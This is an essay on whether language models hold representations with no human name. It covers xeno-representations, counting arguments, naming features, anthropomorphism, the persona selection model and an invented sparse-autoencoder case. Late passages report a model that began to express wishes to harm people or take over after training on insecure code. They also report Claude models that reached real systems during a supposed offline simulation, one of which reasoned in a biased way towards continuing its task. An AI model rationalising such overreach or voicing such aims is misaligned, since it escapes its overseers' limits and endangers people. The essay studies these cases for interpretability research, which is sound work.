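If several explanations survive, researchers can assert what they all share. For example, if every working circuit contains a certain neuron, they can say that the network needs it to compute XOR, without saying which logic gate it implements. With sparse autoencoders, they can make claims about a subspace that appears in every run and remain neutral about the individual features. Such claims are safer but may be very weak. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so saying that a representation lies in their subspace does little to locate it.

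## Whether a posited representation needs a human name

A researcher who reports that the same subspace appears in every training run has posited something inside a network without saying what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues think researchers should do this deliberately, because some of what models represent may have no human name. In September 2026 they introduced the term xeno-representation for a state that a model represents and uses although no adequate human concept corresponds to it. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations, X, are the rest:

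X = M \ H

This claim is stronger than most claims about alien AI. A model could have abilities far beyond people's, goals they do not share, or ideas nobody would have had, and people could still describe them. AlphaZero's chess concepts were new to grandmasters, who still learned them from examples. People can also understand a mermaid by combining the ideas of a human and a fish, so Pierucci and colleagues do not count new combinations of familiar ideas as xeno-representations. All their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

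### The case for positing without naming

Pierucci and colleagues base much of their case on how researchers search. A network could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar categories such as refusal, sentiment and truth. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that the methods favour these categories. Probes are not the only methods that start from human concepts. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image networks, compares units with a fixed list of visual concepts. Researchers who look for "persona vectors", which are directions linked to character traits, start from a written description of the trait. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge its results by whether they can label them afterwards.

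This is a good reason not to treat the published findings as a complete list of what networks represent. But it isn't evidence that unfamiliar representations exist, since the same methods would give the same results if there were none. Pierucci and colleagues expect language models' representations to overlap heavily with human categories, because the models are trained on so much human writing and feedback.

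They also argue that people can use a structure before they can name its parts. Their best example is smell, which is hard to describe in many languages. Researchers have trained a network to place molecules on a "Principal Odor Map", where distances reflect how similar the molecules smell to people. The map also predicts receptor, nerve and behavioural responses to those molecules in distantly related animals. Chemists can test and use such a map without a word for each of its directions.

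### What the counting argument shows

Pierucci and colleagues support their case with a counting argument. Since they count any set of a network's internal states as a property, a network with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties. Four states give 16:

| States in the set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such sets | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Even a small layer can have more properties than there are short descriptions. Suppose a description can have up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30. There are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ such strings, most of them gibberish. A layer of 13 activations, each either on or off, has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible states. If each set of states counts as a property, the layer has 2⁸¹⁹² properties, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Almost none of these could have a description that short. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that some properties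 have no finite description at all.

The arithmetic is right, but a panel of 13 light switches has just as many properties, and that is no reason to think it contains meanings beyond human language. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the count does not show which properties a trained model uses.

The argument looks even weaker if we consider only the properties that a network can compute. Suppose a later unit multiplies each of the 13 activations by a weight, adds up the results and turns on if the total passes a threshold. If the network stores the 13 weights and the threshold in 16 bits each, then 224 bits describe the property exactly, and there are at most 2²²⁴, or about 10⁶⁷, such properties. A more complicated property may need more weights, but the network has to store those too. So any property that a network computes has a finite description, namely the part of the network that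 computes it. The real difficulty is that this description may mean nothing to a person, and counting descriptions does not address that.

### Three marks of a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose to look for states with three marks:

- Reproducible: researchers can find the same internal structure across a defined range of contexts.
- Causally relevant: changing the structure changes the model's computation or behaviour.
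- No stable description: attempts to say what it represents give weak or inconsistent answers, while the structure itself stays the same.

They recommend choosing a candidate on one set of data and testing it on another, because anyone who searches through many states and many effects will find some striking coincidences. They would also compare the effect with that of changing random directions by the same amount. The effect need not be meaningful, as long as researchers measure it the same way each time. For example, a state might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*.

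Reproducibility and causal relevance are sensible requirements for any claim about a network's internal states. The lack of a stable description is weaker evidence, because it depends on which descriptions people have tried. Othello-GPT's representation of the board might have seemed to lack one while researchers were using linear probes for black and white, although it can be described in the familiar terms "mine" and "yours".

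It is also unclear what makes a human concept "adequate". Pierucci and colleagues' hypothetical "echoid" makes distant words in a text more likely to share a feature of spelling. They concede that people could describe it completely, so by their own definition it should belong to H. In another of their examples, a feature is active for a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception to a legal rule, a late branch in a computer program and a picture whose apparent foreground turns out to be background. "Violated expectation" covers these roughly, but the model might be grouping them by something more precise. Whether this is a xeno-representation depends on how rough an adequate description can be, and even "dog" may not match any network's internal state exactly.

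### Whether some concepts are beyond human understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a stricter boundary, reserving the term "alien concepts" for concepts that are effectively untranslatable. They accept that a model may use many concepts that people do not have, but point out that people could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. If their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is right, alien concepts matter little. The principle, in its strong form, is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, or, in its weak form, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either form, and leave others to define the class and prove the conjecture.

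One argument is that people with good tools could perhaps understand any intelligence of a comparable kind, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory. But simulating something is not the same as understanding it. A person could in principle calculate Llama-2's activations by hand and still not know whether any of them represent latitude.

The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but that could be misleading, because the swaps made with the Jacobian lens suggest that a small share of the variance can account for most of the effect on a model's answers.

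If even the weak form is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability researchers should consider changing direction. Pierucci and colleagues are less pessimistic, since researchers could still locate, monitor and restrain a state they did not understand. The difference is partly about aims, because an engineer can build an alarm without interpreting the state, but explaining how the model reasons requires an interpretation.

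In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking makes sense. He considered what could lead us to credit others with a set of concepts. To recognise a stream of noises as language, we have to link some of the noises to the circumstances in which the speakers hold them true, and assume that the speakers are mostly right, which is already the beginning of a translation. If every attempt failed, we would have no reason to think that the noises were a language. Davidson thought that we could make better sense of a partial failure of translation, but only against a background of agreement.

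Davidson's argument poses a serious problem for anyone who thinks a model's concepts might all be alien. It is a weaker objection to positing one unnamed state in a model whose other states researchers understand fairly well, because those states provide the background for interpreting it. Davidson was also writing about speakers and their beliefs, so his argument may not apply to activations, which are not sentences.

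Still, a similar problem arises for single states. Harding's information criterion relates a state R to a property z, so researchers must specify z, though they can use a list of inputs or an instrument reading instead of a word. But they cannot define z as "whatever turns R on", because then R could never be wrong. Until researchers can specify the content independently of R, they have at most a vehicle with unknown content. This is close to what Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel call a quasi-representation.

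### "No concept exists" and "nobody has found one"

One good description would refute the claim that no human concept fits a state, but failed descriptions can't prove it, however many there are. How much a failure counts depends on how likely the labeller was to succeed if a suitable concept existed, and on how probable the claim was beforehand. The following figures are invented.

| Prior probability that no human concept fits | Chance of finding a concept that does fit | Probability that none fits, after a failed search |
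|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 30% | 59% |
| 5% | 80% | 21% |
| 5% | 30% | 7% |

Nobody knows the figures in the first two columns for real models. Researchers could test a labeller on states with known descriptions, but those are probably the easy cases, so its success rate on them would overstate its success rate in general. Repeating the search with the same labeller would add little, since it would tend to miss the same concepts each time.

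Human concepts also change. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts related to hunting that nobody now understands. By this standard, the claim that a state matches no human concept can become false as people form new concepts, so it does not imply that people could never understand the state.

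### New words for machine concepts

Coining a word for a state avoids both forcing it into an existing category and giving up on describing it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued for new words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). The lack of a word is not much of an obstacle in itself. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English speakers can call both blue, but they can still see the difference and describe it in a phrase.

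A new word could simply label a state, as "feature 4,217" does, or it could express a concept that people learn to apply. A researcher could test this by showing volunteers 50 passages in which the state is active and 50 in which it is not, then asking them to sort new passages. If they cannot, the word is only a label. If they do much better than people who have not seen the examples, they have learned something about when the state is active, even if they cannot define the word. If they also use the word reliably with one another, it meets Freiesleben's standard for a human concept. A state might therefore stop being a xeno-representation because people have studied it.

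A tag that sounds like a description can mislead. Pierucci and colleagues suggest "mycelioid", after the networks of threads that fungi form, for a group of AI agents that continues to function while its lines of communication keep changing. Theter​m is easier to remember than a number, but it may lead people to expect other similarities to fungi that nobody has tested.

### Borrowing human words too freely

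The opposite mistake is to give a state a familiar name without evidence that the name fits. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. They argue that the assumptions behind these terms, though often useful, can also limit research. One example is the assumption that a model has to reason in natural language.

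Networks can now recognise objects and write text, but they need not have learned the concepts people use to do so, because there may be several ways to do a task. A network could distinguish sweaters from shoes by their shape, by pleats and laces, by the texture of the fabric or by the background of the photographs. Freiesleben examines a common argument for using human terms, which wrongly concludes from networks' success at such tasks that they must have learned human concepts.

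There is evidence that networks use features that people ignore. Adding noise too faint for people to notice can make an image classifier label a panda a gibbon. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues traced such errors to features that reliably predict the right answer in ordinary images but that people do not use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do. People may still be able to understand such concepts and describe them clearly, for example as "the texture typical of sweaters".

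For a part of a network to represent a human concept, Freiesleben requires that it be active when the concept applies, and that removing or changing it alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks the evidence that single units meet these conditions is weak, and criticises Network Dissection in particular. This method compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the part that people have labelled:

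score = area in both ÷ area in either

Its developers counted a unit as matching a concept if it scored above 4%, and the best examples they showed scored no more than 30%. Suppose a wheel covers 100 pixels and a unit is also active over 100 pixels. If they share just 8 pixels, they cover 192 in total, so the score is 8 ÷ 192, or 4.2%, and the unit counts as a "wheel" unit.

In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units linked to a class reduced accuracy on that class by only about 8% on average, although the loss reached 50% in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, but this prediction could be wrong if the units can substitute for one another. His criticism also concerns single units in older models, mostly trained on images. A direction across many units could meet both conditions,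 as the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT arguably do.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) suggests a reason networks might not develop human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and nobody trained the networks in question to do so. The argument is weaker for language models, which learn from what people have written to each other, but it might apply again to models trained to work together. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained on a joint task developed codes that worked almost perfectly but people could hardly interpret. In other experiments, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for success at the task.

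Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against both anthropomorphic bias, which is attributing human qualities to a model without justification, and anthropocentric bias, which is holding a model to human standards without justification. They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias.

One form is to treat every failure as a lack of ability. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Someone relying on the original comparison might have wrongly denied that the models had this grammatical ability.

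The other form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a method unlike the human one cannot show real competence. A network that added numbers by a general method no person uses would still be competent at addition, whereas one that had only memorised sums would not. Likewise, a state can represent numbers without matching the way people think about them.

Millière and Rathkopf would let researchers start their search with human categories, as long as they are willing to revise those categories to fit the results. In time this might produce a new set of categories suited to machines. They also warn that interpretability can encourage anthropomorphism, because researchers can sometimes decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does. Their approach to naming seems right. "Deception" can be a useful first guess about a state, but researchers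 should drop the name if the state is equally active when a model writes fiction or makes an honest mistake.

### Why human psychological terms might fit anyway

Some human terms may suit language models better than these warnings suggest. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the fact that a model has to predict text by and about many kinds of people. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job Linda has applied for, it helps to model what each wants and believes. The paper proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many such characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to.

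The proposal explains some otherwise puzzling results. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. According to the persona selection model, training favours the kind of character that would have given the answers in the training data. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, but someone who writes insecure code on request may just be helpful.

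Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found features in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. The feature that most influenced the harmful behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. In this case the human description was more than a convenient label, because it connected results that a description of the code alone would not have.

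Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behaviour in AI assistants to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and they recommend that developers monitor a list of such traits. They acknowledge that the evidence may be biased, because states that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than states it acquires later. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones. Pierucci and colleagues have a similar worry about methods that favour human categories.

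The two proposals are more compatible than they appear. Marks and colleagues apply psychological terms to the Assistant, which they compare to a character in a story, but are much more cautious about applying them to the model that produces it. A reader can understand a character's jealousy without knowing how the author's brain works. Likewise, "resentful" might describe the Assistant accurately even if some of the states that produce its next word had no human name. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains.

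They do disagree with Pierucci and colleagues about where to look for danger, and one recent case fits either view. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up let them reach real systems. According to Pierucci and colleagues, one model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Anthropic described this as biased reasoning towards a conclusion that let the model continue its task. This is a familiar human failing, as the persona selection model would lead us to expect. But Anthropic also warned against inferring the beliefs of another of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from its written reasoning. Pierucci and colleagues say the case shows that readable explanations can be incomplete, but is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

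A more direct test would check whether unlabelled states improve predictions. Suppose that probes for a list of familiar traits predict 70% of harmful actions in new situations, and that adding unlabelled states raises this to 85% without more false alarms. The list would then be missing something important, but researchers would still have to find out whether it was a xeno-representation or an ordinary trait that nobody had thought to include.

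### An invented case

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model and finds that feature 4,217 is active in some mathematical proofs, recipes and letters of complaint. The same direction turns up in 18 of 19 other autoencoders trained from different random weights.

In her first experiments, she notices that suppressing the feature makes the model less likely to end an answer with a word from its opening sentence. She finalizes her method and repeats the test on 2,000 new prompts.

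| Change to the model | Answers whose last sentence repeats an uncommon word from the first |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Suppress feature 4,217 | 22% |
| Suppress a random direction of similar size | 39% |
| Strengthen feature 4,217 | 58% |

Suppressing the feature also makes the model worse at predicting human-written text, but only in passages where the feature is normally active. She then asks two colleagues and three language models to label the feature. They suggest "formal writing", "instructions", "closure", "lists" and "complaints". None of these labels predicts the feature's activity on new text with a correlation above 0.21.

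| Claim | May she make it? |
|---|---|
| The model has a direction that she can find again with this method | Yes |
| Changing it affects how answers to prompts like these end | Yes |
| The model uses it to predict some kinds of text | Yes |
| It represents something | Tentatively, since it seems to track some regularity that helps with prediction |
| It represents endings that echo their openings | No, because that is one effect of changing it, and may not be its content |
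| None of the five labels fits well | Yes |
| No human concept fits | No |
| The model understands something that people cannot | No |

She can also use the feature without naming it. If its activity reliably predicted some kind of faulty answer, it could serve as a warning sign, as long as she kept checking that the prediction held in new conditions.

A year later, someone suggests that the feature represents something the writer has set aside to come back to, such as a case in a proof that is left for later, half the butter in a recipe, or a refund that is mentioned early in a letter and demanded at the end. The new label predicts the feature's activity on new text with a correlation of 0.93, and editing the feature makes the model return to such things more or less often. The claims the researcher was justified in making are still true, including that the first five labels did not fit.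 If she had announced a concept beyond human understanding, she would now have to withdraw that claim.
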